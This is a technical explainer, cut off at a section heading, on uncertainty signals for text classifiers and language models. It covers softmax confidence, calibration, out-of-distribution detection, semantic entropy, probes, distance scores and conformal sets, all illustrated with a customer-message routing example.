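# Do Uncertainty Signals Flag Errors on Unfamiliar Text? Testing Confidence Scores and Conformal Sets in Language Tasks

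## What uncertainty signals are asked to do

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that deals with how far to trust a model's output. In language systems, it usually means giving each output a confidence score, an entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over the possible answers), or a set of candidate answers in place of a single one. People use these signals to decide which outputs to act on and which to pass to a human. They rely on the signals most with out-of-distribution (OOD) text, because models tend to make more mistakes there. OOD text differs systematically from the data used to train the model or to set its threshold, while in-distribution text resembles that data.

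Suppose an online shop in Britain uses a classifier to send each customer message to one of four teams: billing, delivery, returns or account access. Its developers trained it on two years of messages from British customers about kitchen goods. When the shop opens in India and starts selling smart speakers, messages mention payment systems, courier depots and faults absent from the training data. Some still belong to one of the four teams, and some belong to none. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of requests to a dialogue system for *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. It includes 150 supported request types, along with requests that fit none of them. The classifiers they tried sorted the supported requests well but had trouble recognising those that fit none of the types.

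### From logits to probabilities

For each message, the classifier computes four raw scores, called logits, one for each team. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The largest, 0.83, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the most common confidence score.

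Three properties of this formula matter below. First, a small change in a logit can change the probabilities a lot, because the exponential grows quickly. Raising the top logit from 4 to 5 lifts the MSP from 0.83 to 0.93. Second, only differences between logits count. Subtracting ten from all four leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a message that scores poorly for every team can get the same probabilities as one that scores well for a single team. Third, the four probabilities must add up to one, so the formula can't assign any probability to "none of these". Large language models end in the same operation, but they apply the softmax to their whole dictionary of tokens (words and word pieces) and repeat it for each token they write (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*).

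### Four jobs that come apart

The shop might want any of four things from its signal. Error detection means that wrongly routed messages get lower confidence than correctly routed ones. OOD detection means that the signal separates unfamiliar messages from familiar ones, whether or not the routing is right. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy at every level, so that 80% of messages with confidence 0.8 are correctly routed. Set coverage applies when the system returns a set of teams, and is the share of messages whose set contains the right one. Conformal methods, for example, use labelled examples to build sets meant to contain the right team with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

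Error detection differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection because a classifier can be right on unfamiliar text and wrong on familiar text. For example, the classifier correctly sends "My parcel has sat at the Pune hub since Monday" to delivery, even though Pune is absent from the training data. "I returned the kettle and you charged me again" could have come from any British customer, but the classifier sends it to returns instead of billing. A perfect OOD detector would therefore flag the correctly classified Pune message and miss the error on the kettle message.

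Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how well a flawless detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch a network's mistakes. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs, and could simulate the detector because they knew which images were unfamiliar. When the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in at least half of the runs, because those mistakes fell on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, such as blurred or brightened copies, it missed more mistakes and also rejected many correct predictions. The 7% figure does not transfer to text, because it depends on how many familiar images the test included and how often the network failed on them. However, both kinds of disagreement do transfer,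 since a language model can also be wrong on familiar text and right on unfamiliar text.

Detecting unfamiliar text and detecting errors overlap more when a message has no valid label. "The speaker won't pair with my phone" is a technical question that none of the four teams handles, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong, and recognising the message as unfamiliar also catches an error. Researchers call this semantic shift, as opposed to covariate shift, where the wording or source changes but the right label is still on the list. Even under semantic shift, a softmax score may be a poor way to detect unfamiliar text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that it measures doubt about which known label to choose, not doubt about whether the input is of a familiar kind. One of their tests used BART, a language model trained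 to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar sentence pairs passed, more than 92% of the pairs from each of two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI, also passed. OOD detection therefore failed almost completely, though error detection may still have worked on SNLI, which uses the same three labels, because the model's confident answers there may be correct.

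Good calibration is also neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting errors. Suppose the classifier routes 85% of messages correctly and the shop gives every message a confidence of 0.85. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate correct routings from wrong ones. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can likewise be calibrated but uninformative if it returns the overall frequency of each label for every input. Suppose instead that every correct routing gets 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97. A threshold of 0.98 catches all the errors, but the scores are poorly calibrated, since none of the messages scored 0.97 is right. Rescaling the scores without changing their order changes calibration but not ranking. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*,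 treat ranking and calibration as two separate ways to improve a confidence score.

Calibration also does not imply any ability to recognise unfamiliar text. If the classifier routes 85% of Indian messages correctly too, the constant score stays calibrated in both countries but cannot be used to distinguish their messages. Conversely, a filter that spots Indian place names might identify the new messages very well even if its output is unrelated to the chance that a message is routed correctly.

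Set coverage is the easiest of the four to achieve without learning anything. A system that returns all four teams for a random nine in ten messages, and an empty set for the rest, reaches 90% coverage on any message that has a valid label. Its sets don't flag errors or unfamiliar text. Good scores also don't guarantee coverage. The scores of 0.99 and 0.97 separate right from wrong perfectly, and the constant score of 0.85 is calibrated, but with either one, if the shop returns only the top team each time, coverage is 85% and misses a 90% target. No set can cover the message about the speaker that will not pair, because none of the four teams is a valid label for it.

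Coverage is also an average, so it can hide low coverage in one group. If 900 British messages have 95% coverage and 100 Indian messages have 45%, then 855 plus 45 of the 1,000 messages are covered. That is exactly the promised 90%, yet more than half of the Indian customers' sets lack the right team. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes marginal coverage, which averages over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which must hold for (almost) every particular input. A buyer who hears "90% coverage" will easily assume it means conditional coverage. Calibration has the same weakness, since overconfidence on one group can offset underconfidence on another.

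### Ambiguity and ignorance in one number

Another difficulty is that an uncertainty signal can rise or fall for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word (it means head), while they have no way to find out the result of the toss in advance. Uncertainty that comes from the data themselves, as with the coin, is called aleatoric. Uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge is called epistemic, and more training data or a better model can reduce it.

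The shop's messages involve both kinds of uncertainty. "I was charged for a parcel that never came" could go to billing or to delivery, and two experienced employees might disagree. "UPI debited, order not showing" refers to an Indian payment system. An employee in Mumbai would send it to billing, but the term was not in the classifier's training data. The classifier might output 0.5 for billing and 0.5 for delivery in both cases. The sensible response is to ask the customer about the first message and to collect Indian training data for the second. The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty can also shift. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two overlapping classes can become separable once the model receives an additional feature, so if the shop attached the order record to each message, some of what now counts as irreducible ambiguity would disappear.

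A single distribution over labels cannot show which kind of uncertainty produced it, but several models together can, at least in principle. Li and colleagues give the standard identity, in which the entropy of the models' averaged prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus the mutual information between the label and the choice of model (the epistemic part). Suppose two classifiers are trained separately on the shop's data. On the parcel message, both output fifty-fifty, so the averaged prediction and each individual prediction have one bit of entropy, and the epistemic part is zero. On the UPI message, one classifier assigns all its probability to billing and the other to delivery. The average is again fifty-fifty, with one bit of entropy, but each individual prediction has zero entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. The entropy of the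 average is therefore the same for both messages, although the kind of uncertainty differs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) accordingly treats entropy as a good measure of either kind only where the other is already known to be low.

A single softmax classifier may fail to signal unfamiliar text, which is worse than mixing the two kinds of uncertainty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a softmax layer can learn to give middling probabilities where classes overlap, because the training data contain such cases, yet stay confident far from the training data. The classifier could therefore give the UPI message a score of 0.97 for account access.

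Li and colleagues think that epistemic uncertainty, even when properly isolated, is the wrong detector for unfamiliar text. If the classifier were trained on endless British messages, its parameters would settle completely and its epistemic uncertainty would shrink towards zero, even with no Indian messages in the training data. In an image experiment with three classes, they found that an approximate Bayesian method, which keeps a range of plausible parameters instead of one setting, became worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs as the familiar training data grew.

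Language models that write free text add a further complication, because a clear question can have many right answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 question triplets, each with one version that has a single answer, one that accepts any of several, and one too vague to answer. They ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored how well each method rejected bad answers first, on a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. Every method did best on the single-answer questions. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of sampled answers after grouping those that mean the same, scored 0.589 there, 0.429 where several answers were right, and 0.444 on a mixture of clear and vague questions. Scores drop when several answers are right because those answers share the probability. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four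 correct answers, each gets 0.25, which looks like ignorance. On vague questions, by contrast, the models picked one reading and answered it consistently, hardly ever asking for clarification, and their uncertainty stayed lower than on questions they got wrong.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, seem to report the reverse, that ambiguity causes false alarms. For example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has can reasonably answer 256 (the total) or 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). A predictor based on semantic entropy alone put the chance of error at 73.8%, and adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered it to 0.0%. Much of the conflict comes from how answers are marked. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept an answer that fits any valid reading, whereas Goloburda and colleagues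 accept only a request for clarification when the question is vague. High uncertainty on an ambiguous question is therefore a false alarm under the first rule and a success under the second. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that the two-way split of uncertainty fits poorly with agents that hold a conversation over many turns. The split remains useful for a classifier with four fixed labels.

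### The softmax baseline and its first large test under shift

The practice of using one score for several tasks can be traced to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which presented error detection and OOD detection as two related problems and proposed the MSP as a baseline for both. A later survey, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

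They were frank that the MSP is misleading as a probability. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Their point was that wrong and unfamiliar inputs still tend to score lower than correct ones, which is enough for ranking. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (or a familiar input higher than an unfamiliar one), where 50% is a coin flip. Their text results include these:

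| Training text | AUROC for errors | Unfamiliar text | AUROC for unfamiliar text | Mean MSP on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 82% | Product reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 89% | 5 withheld subjects | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 91% | 12 withheld subjects | 95% | 47% |
| Wall Street Journal, word classes | 96% | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| Wall Street Journal, word classes | 96% | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

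How well a signal detects errors does not predict how well it detects OOD text. The model that labels word classes (noun, verb and so on) has the best error detection in the table and, on weblogs, the worst OOD detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weblog result to weblogs being closer in style to newswire than tweets are. The 95% for product reviews also needs a caveat. Each review still has a right answer, positive or negative, so a threshold that screens out such reviews may discard many that the model classifies correctly.

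Three years later, Ovadia and colleagues ran a large test of calibration, comparing the plain MSP with remedies including temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out familiar data, and ensembles, which average several separately trained networks. They applied 16 kinds of distortion to images, at five strengths. With every method, accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and small shifts but fell behind ensembles as the shift increased. On advertising data with scrambled features, the probabilities from temperature scaling had a larger squared error than those of the uncorrected model.

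Their text experiment supports a narrower claim. They trained a recurrent network, which reads text word by word, on ten newsgroup subjects and tested it on ten others and on unrelated sentences. None of the model's labels is correct for these new inputs, so the experiment could show whether entropy rose but not how calibration decays on text that still has a right answer. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the ten other subjects, and temperature scaling hardly raised it. The image and advertising results are a more relevant warning for the shop. A confidence score corrected on British messages may be accurate in Britain but wrong in India, and nothing in the British data would reveal the problem. These models were small by present standards, and later sections cover work up to 2026 on fine-tuned transformers and large language models.

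## Computing confidence scores from a text model

Of the many confidence signals developers can compute from a text model, the MSP takes the least computation. Others use the probability of a whole written answer, the agreement between repeated answers, a confidence rating the model generates, its internal states (the vectors of numbers a network computes while producing its output), or the distance between a new text and the training data. The choice depends first on how much of the model a developer can access. A company that rents a model online may receive only text, perhaps with token probabilities, while one that runs an open model can also read the internal states.

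| Signal | Access needed | Cost beyond one ordinary output |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, margin, entropy | Probabilities of all labels | None |
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Self-consistency, answer entropy | Text only | *k* sampled answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus token probabilities in one version | *k* sampled answers and up to *k*(*k* − 1) passes of a comparison model |
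| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or a second prompt |
| Trained probe | Internal states | Labelled examples once, then almost nothing |
| Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours | Internal states or a separate embedding model, and training texts | A short calculation, or a search through stored vectors |
| Perturbation consistency | Predictions on altered inputs | One pass per alteration |
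| Similarity-distance-magnitude activation | Internal states and labelled texts | A small trained layer, and a search for every input |

The size of a conformal set can also serve as an uncertainty signal, but a developer has to build the set from a score like these.

### Scores for a fixed list of labels

For a classifier with label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the three standard scores are

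$$\text{MSP} = \max_k p_k, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities and $H$ is the entropy in bits. Some papers take the margin between logits instead, which equals the natural logarithm of $p_{(1)}/p_{(2)}$.

Suppose the shop's classifier gives one message the probabilities (0.48, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07). The MSP is 0.48 and the margin is 0.18. The four entropy terms are 0.51, 0.52, 0.41 and 0.27, which add up to 1.71 bits, close to the maximum of 2 bits for four labels. A second message gets (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Its MSP is 0.97, its margin is 0.96, and its entropy is 0.04 plus three times 0.066, or 0.24 bits. All three scores rank the second prediction as safer.

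The MSP, margin and entropy don't always rank predictions the same way. Given the probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) and (0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16), the MSP and the margin both rank the first as less certain, but entropy ranks the second as less certain, at 1.76 bits against 1 bit. The margin is useful when the main risk is confusion between two teams, and entropy is useful when the probability may scatter over many.

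Developers often divide the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) used the MSP to find requests that a dialogue system does not support, much like the shop's smart-speaker questions, and tried temperatures above one. With more than two labels, changing the temperature can change which of two messages has the higher MSP. For example, logits of (12, 12, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.50 and logits of (2, 0, 0, 0) give 0.71, but at a temperature of 10 the values are 0.38 and 0.29. A developer who changes the temperature should measure the ranking again. Raising the temperature also helps when the softmax saturates, meaning that many messages get an MSP of exactly 1.00000 in the computer's arithmetic and can't be ranked. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* suggests dividing the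 logits by ten before computing the softmax and its entropy.

### Why softmax confidence can stay high on strange inputs

The softmax uses only the differences between logits, so a gap of about 4.6 gives the second message its score of 0.97 whatever produced the gap. The message may closely resemble thousands of billing messages, or it may be unlike anything in the training data but contain one feature that happens to raise the billing logit.

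*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an extreme version of this problem occurs in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the rates almost always differ between labels, so the gap between the top logit and the rest grows without limit and the MSP approaches 1. The proof requires only the mild condition that no two labels have identical linear parts.

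With two labels and a logit gap equal to the scaling factor, the MSP is 0.73 at a factor of 1, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10. Temperature scaling cannot solve the problem, because a temperature of 2 only halves the gap, and the MSP still reaches 0.993 at a factor of 10 instead of 5.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the analysis to inputs in which a single feature, such as one measurement in a patient's record, grows without limit. Under similar conditions, the network's prediction settles at a fixed value, and so does any uncertainty score computed from it. The same is true of the disagreement between members of an ensemble, because each member settles at its own fixed prediction. If all of them happen to settle on the same label, their disagreement disappears on these extreme inputs, where it should be largest.

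Both remedies in this line of work change the network or its training. Hein and colleagues trained image classifiers to give all labels equal probability when the input is noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability comes to dominate those of the original classes as a ReLU network's input moves away from the training data. This class serves as a "none of these" option, which an ordinary softmax lacks.

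It is less clear how much of this applies to text. The proof by Hein and colleagues requires inputs that can be scaled up without limit, and text cannot be scaled this way. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also contain operations that are not piecewise linear. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* argues that deep networks often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs, not more. The final layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, and an unfamiliar input tends to contain fewer of them. Its internal vector is then shorter, which lowers confidence in the same way as a higher temperature.

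When that mechanism fails, the paper attributes more of the failure to feature overlap, where the network maps a familiar and an unfamiliar input to the same internal vector. In image networks trained from scratch, overlap lowered AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs by 7.4 percentage points. Confident extrapolation, together with ambiguity among the training classes, lowered it by 4.2. Both losses almost vanished in networks first trained on a large general image collection, although the unfamiliar images in those tests were easy to tell from the familiar ones (for example, pictures of flowers given to a network for cancer scans). In the shop, "The speaker won't pair with my phone" might share its strongest cue, "phone", with messages about login codes. If the classifier has discarded everything else, the final vector looks like that of an ordinary account-access message, and no score computed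 from that vector can distinguish the two.

### The probability of a written answer

A language model that writes an answer $s$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$ assigns a probability to each token given those before it. The product is the sequence probability, and its $L$-th root is the length-normalised version:

$$C(x,s) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x), \qquad C_{\text{norm}}(x,s) = C(x,s)^{1/L}.$$

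Normalisation is necessary because the product of token probabilities shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, while the normalised score is 0.9 for both.

However, averaging can obscure a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes a ten-token sentence saying that a refund takes 14 days, with probability 0.99 for nine of the tokens and 0.30 for "14". The plain product is 0.27, but the normalised score is 0.88. The shop needs the probability of the answer token alone, 0.30, but that token is hard to find automatically in free text. Liu and colleagues describe compromises that weight the tokens by the model's attention to them or by their importance to the meaning.

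A language model can also work as a classifier if its answers are restricted to a fixed set. A developer can ask for "Yes" or "No", read the probabilities of those two tokens, and rescale them to add up to one. If the model gives "Yes" 0.03 and "No" 0.01, rescaling produces a confidence of 0.75, although the model put 96% of its probability on other tokens. This may well happen with an unusual input, so the two tokens' total probability before rescaling is worth recording.

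Liu and colleagues also distinguish confidence, which describes one output, from uncertainty, which describes the whole distribution. For example, a system that samples from the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) will occasionally output a label with confidence 0.01, even though uncertainty, measured as entropy, is low.

Sequence probability's main weakness is that it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer but get different scores. On unfamiliar text, this can make scores too low or too high. A correct answer containing an unusual Indian place name gets a low score because the name is hard to predict, while a fluent statement of the British refund policy gets a high one,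 even if Indian customers have different terms.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling needs no access to probabilities. The developer asks the same question $k$ times with some randomness in the choice of tokens and counts how often each answer $a$ appears. If $n_a$ is that count, then

$$\text{self-consistency} = \max_a \frac{n_a}{k}, \qquad \text{answer entropy} = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{k}\log_2\frac{n_a}{k}.$$

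Suppose four of five samples about the refund give 14 days and one gives 7. Self-consistency is 0.8, and answer entropy is 0.26 plus 0.46, or 0.72 bits. If all five give 14 days, self-consistency is 1 and the entropy is zero.

Five samples give a coarse and noisy estimate. Answer entropy can take only seven values, so many questions will tie. A model that gives its most likely answer 80% of the time will produce five identical answers in about a third of cases ($0.8^5 = 0.33$). Fifteen samples reduce that to 3.5% but take three times as much computation. A low sampling temperature reduces randomness, so the answers agree more without being any more accurate. For a one-token label, sampling is a noisy way to estimate probabilities that the softmax already gives exactly. It is more useful when the service does not provide those probabilities, or when the model reasons at length and can reach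 the same answer by different routes.

The more serious problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors in nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A chatbot that learned only the British refund policy will make this kind of error in India, answering "14 days" every time with an answer entropy of zero.

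A second model can help here, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made self-consistent errors. The second model will help less if both models have read the British policy and neither has seen the Indian one.

### Grouping answers by meaning

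Counting exact strings exaggerates disagreement. If the five samples are "14 days", "14 days", "Fourteen days", "You'll have it in 14 days" and "7 days", there are four different strings and the entropy is 1.92 bits. Grouping the first four samples, which mean the same thing, lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, the value for a 4–1 split.

Semantic entropy automates this grouping. The procedure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers, places two of them in the same group if each entails the other, and adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. It then computes

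$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. A simpler version replaces these probabilities with the share of samples in each group and therefore works on text alone. The judge of entailment is usually a separate, smaller model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing all pairs of ten answers in both directions takes 90 passes of that model.

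The result can only be as good as the grouping of answers by meaning. Hoche and colleagues tested the usual comparison methods on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, so it would often split one meaning into several groups. A general sentence encoder, which turns each sentence into a vector, made the opposite mistake and gave 0.91 to pairs in which only the key fact differed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports better results. Groupings made with an entailment model, a large language model and sentence vectors all came close to a human annotator's, scoring between 0.84 and 0.89 on an index where 1 means identical groups. The two results are compatible because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs to expose particular weaknesses.

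Their solution is an encoder that reads each answer together with its question. They trained it on samples from an 8-billion-parameter model to place correct answers to a question close together and wrong ones further away. It needs one pass per answer instead of one per pair of answers, and it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 comparisons. But any comparison model may be given unfamiliar text. Entailment models mostly learn from well-formed sentences, and the one in the test gave an average similarity of 0.27 between a correct answer written as a full sentence and the bare name that answered the question. Messages that mix Hindi and English could cause similar problems.

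Even if answers were grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy would still miss self-consistent errors. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains that semantic entropy measures the aleatoric part of uncertainty for one given model. Estimating the epistemic part would require averaging over many plausible models, which is very hard with billions of parameters. A semantic entropy of zero therefore means only that this model would give the same answer again. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors and found an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, but this result was likely because they selected errors on which all samples agreed.

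### Stated confidence and trained predictors

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, such as "90% confident", and divide it by 100. This uses only a few tokens and works with any service. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing ties it to the model's internal probabilities. Shorinwa and colleagues report that stated confidence is generally miscalibrated. In one of their examples, a model outputs a wrong figure for the lowest temperature recorded in Antarctica, followed by a stated confidence of 100%. In another, GPT-4o mini names a cookbook by an author who probably does not exist. When the user asks how confident it is, it responds with an apology and a second book, which is real but by someone else.

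A related score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. Computing it requires token probabilities, but the score is continuous, unlike the round numbers that models tend to give when asked to state their confidence. Both methods share a weakness on unfamiliar text, because the model has to judge the answer without the relevant knowledge.

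A developer with labelled examples can train a separate predictor of correctness. One such predictor is a probe, a small classifier that takes an internal state $h$ as its input. The simplest probe computes $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are learned from the labelled examples. Tan and colleagues used a small neural network on the state at the last token, choosing the layer that worked best on validation data. They also trained a second probe on the states of another model that read the same answer, and took a weighted average of the two scores. This improved the detection of self-consistent errors but required running a second model. A predictor can also work from text alone when the service returns nothing else. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, trained an auxiliary model to predict confidence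 from only the question and the answer.

Trained predictors depend on their training examples. A probe may learn that long British delivery complaints are usually easy, a pattern that need not hold in India. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, so they need no correct answers for training and no repeated sampling in use. However, even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give low uncertainty to an error that the model repeats every time.

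### Distance from the training data

Distance scores address the question that the softmax ignores, namely whether the training data contained anything similar. The Mahalanobis distance compares a message's internal vector $h$ with the average vector $\mu_k$ of each class, allowing for the spread of the training data through a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$D(h) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)}.$$

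Suppose vectors have two dimensions, and the training messages have a standard deviation of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A message two units from the class average along the first dimension has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. Two units along the second gives a distance of 4, because training messages rarely vary that much in that direction. A nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to the closest training vector, or to the *k*-th closest. It avoids assumptions about the shape of the data, but the system must store and search the training vectors. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training vectors and use $-\log \hat q(h)$ as the uncertainty, where $\hat q$ is the estimated density.

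These scores can flag a message that lies far from all four classes even if the softmax is confident. Like any detector of unfamiliar text, they may still flag the correctly routed Pune message and pass the misrouted kettle message. They also fail when the network has discarded the unusual part of the message. A separate general-purpose embedding model might keep more of it, but its distances may reflect differences in spelling or politeness that don't affect routing.

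### Adding information to the softmax

Perturbation consistency is one of two recent attempts to supplement softmax confidence. It alters the input slightly and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested it on images, using six mild changes such as a small rotation, a slight blur and added noise. Their consistency score averages two quantities: the share of changes that leave the label the same, and one minus the average change in the MSP.

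They proved that a change can flip the label only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert,$$

where $\gamma$ is the logit margin of the original input and $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the overall size of the change in the logits. For the probabilities (0.48, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07), the logit margin is 0.47, so the logits have to move by at least 0.33. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), they have to move by at least 3.2. The original output already contains the margin, so consistency adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same original logits move by different amounts. On clean images they hardly did. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.515, close to a coin flip. The consistency score was accordingly worse than the MSP at detecting errors, by 0.057 in AUROC for one group of networks, while taking 8 to 15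 times as long to compute.

Consistency did help where something had inflated the confidence itself. On images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. When an attacker had altered images slightly to fool the network, consistency separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the MSP. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then succeeded. The gain under noise depended on having labelled examples of similar noise. When Kalita and Singh fitted a combined score on other kinds of distortion and applied it to noise, the gain was only 0.002. A deployed system facing a new kind of shift would also lack labelled examples of it.

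None of these experiments used text, and text has no equivalent of a two-degree rotation. Liu and colleagues describe SPUQ, a method for language models that paraphrases the prompt or inserts dummy tokens. A paraphrase can change which team should handle a message, so a changed prediction does not always indicate fragility.

The second proposal builds distance into the softmax. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, replaces the usual formula with

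$$\text{sdm}(z)_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d z_c}}.$$

To find $q$, the system sorts the training examples by distance from the new input and counts how many in a row, starting with the nearest, have the label predicted for the new input and were themselves classified correctly. The value of $d$, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of held-out labelled examples that were further from their nearest training example than the new input is. The system calculates this share for each label and uses the lowest. Setting $q = e - 2$ and $d = 1$ gives the ordinary softmax.

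For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the top label a probability of 0.83. The formula can raise or lower that probability, but it never moves another label ahead of it. If the nearest training example has a different label and the message is moderately far away, with $q = 0$ and $d = 0.5$, the top probability falls to 0.48. With 100 matching neighbours and $d = 0.9$, it rises above 0.999. If the message is further away than every held-out example, $d$ is zero and each label gets 0.25, whatever the logits are.

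Schmaltz added this layer to two language models, along with a selection rule that admits only predictions in a region of the calibration set where the thresholds for all labels reach 0.95. Schmaltz trained the layer to classify film reviews and tested it on tweets. With the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5, a plain softmax threshold of 0.95 admitted 96% of the tweets, of which 78% were correct. The new method admitted about 1%, all of them correct. On film reviews, the new method admitted 68% with 99% accuracy, while the plain softmax admitted 98% with 93% accuracy.

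Much of the caution on tweets came from training any new layer, since a similar layer with an ordinary softmax accepted only 9% of them, with 85% accuracy. The perfect score also rests on roughly fifty tweets, so the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. The method sets aside many tweets that the model could classify, since Phi-3.5 with its original output layer got about three quarters of all the tweets right. A shop that relied on the stricter rule would avoid nearly all confident errors on unfamiliar messages but would send almost all of those messages to its staff.

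## Building conformal sets and reading their size

Conformal prediction builds sets of labels that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. For the message "I was charged for a parcel that never came", it might return both billing and delivery and leave an employee to choose. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method over several decades (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). Many people also treat the size of a set as an uncertainty signal, reading one label as confidence and several as doubt, but the method only guarantees how often the sets contain the right answer.

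### From calibration scores to a set

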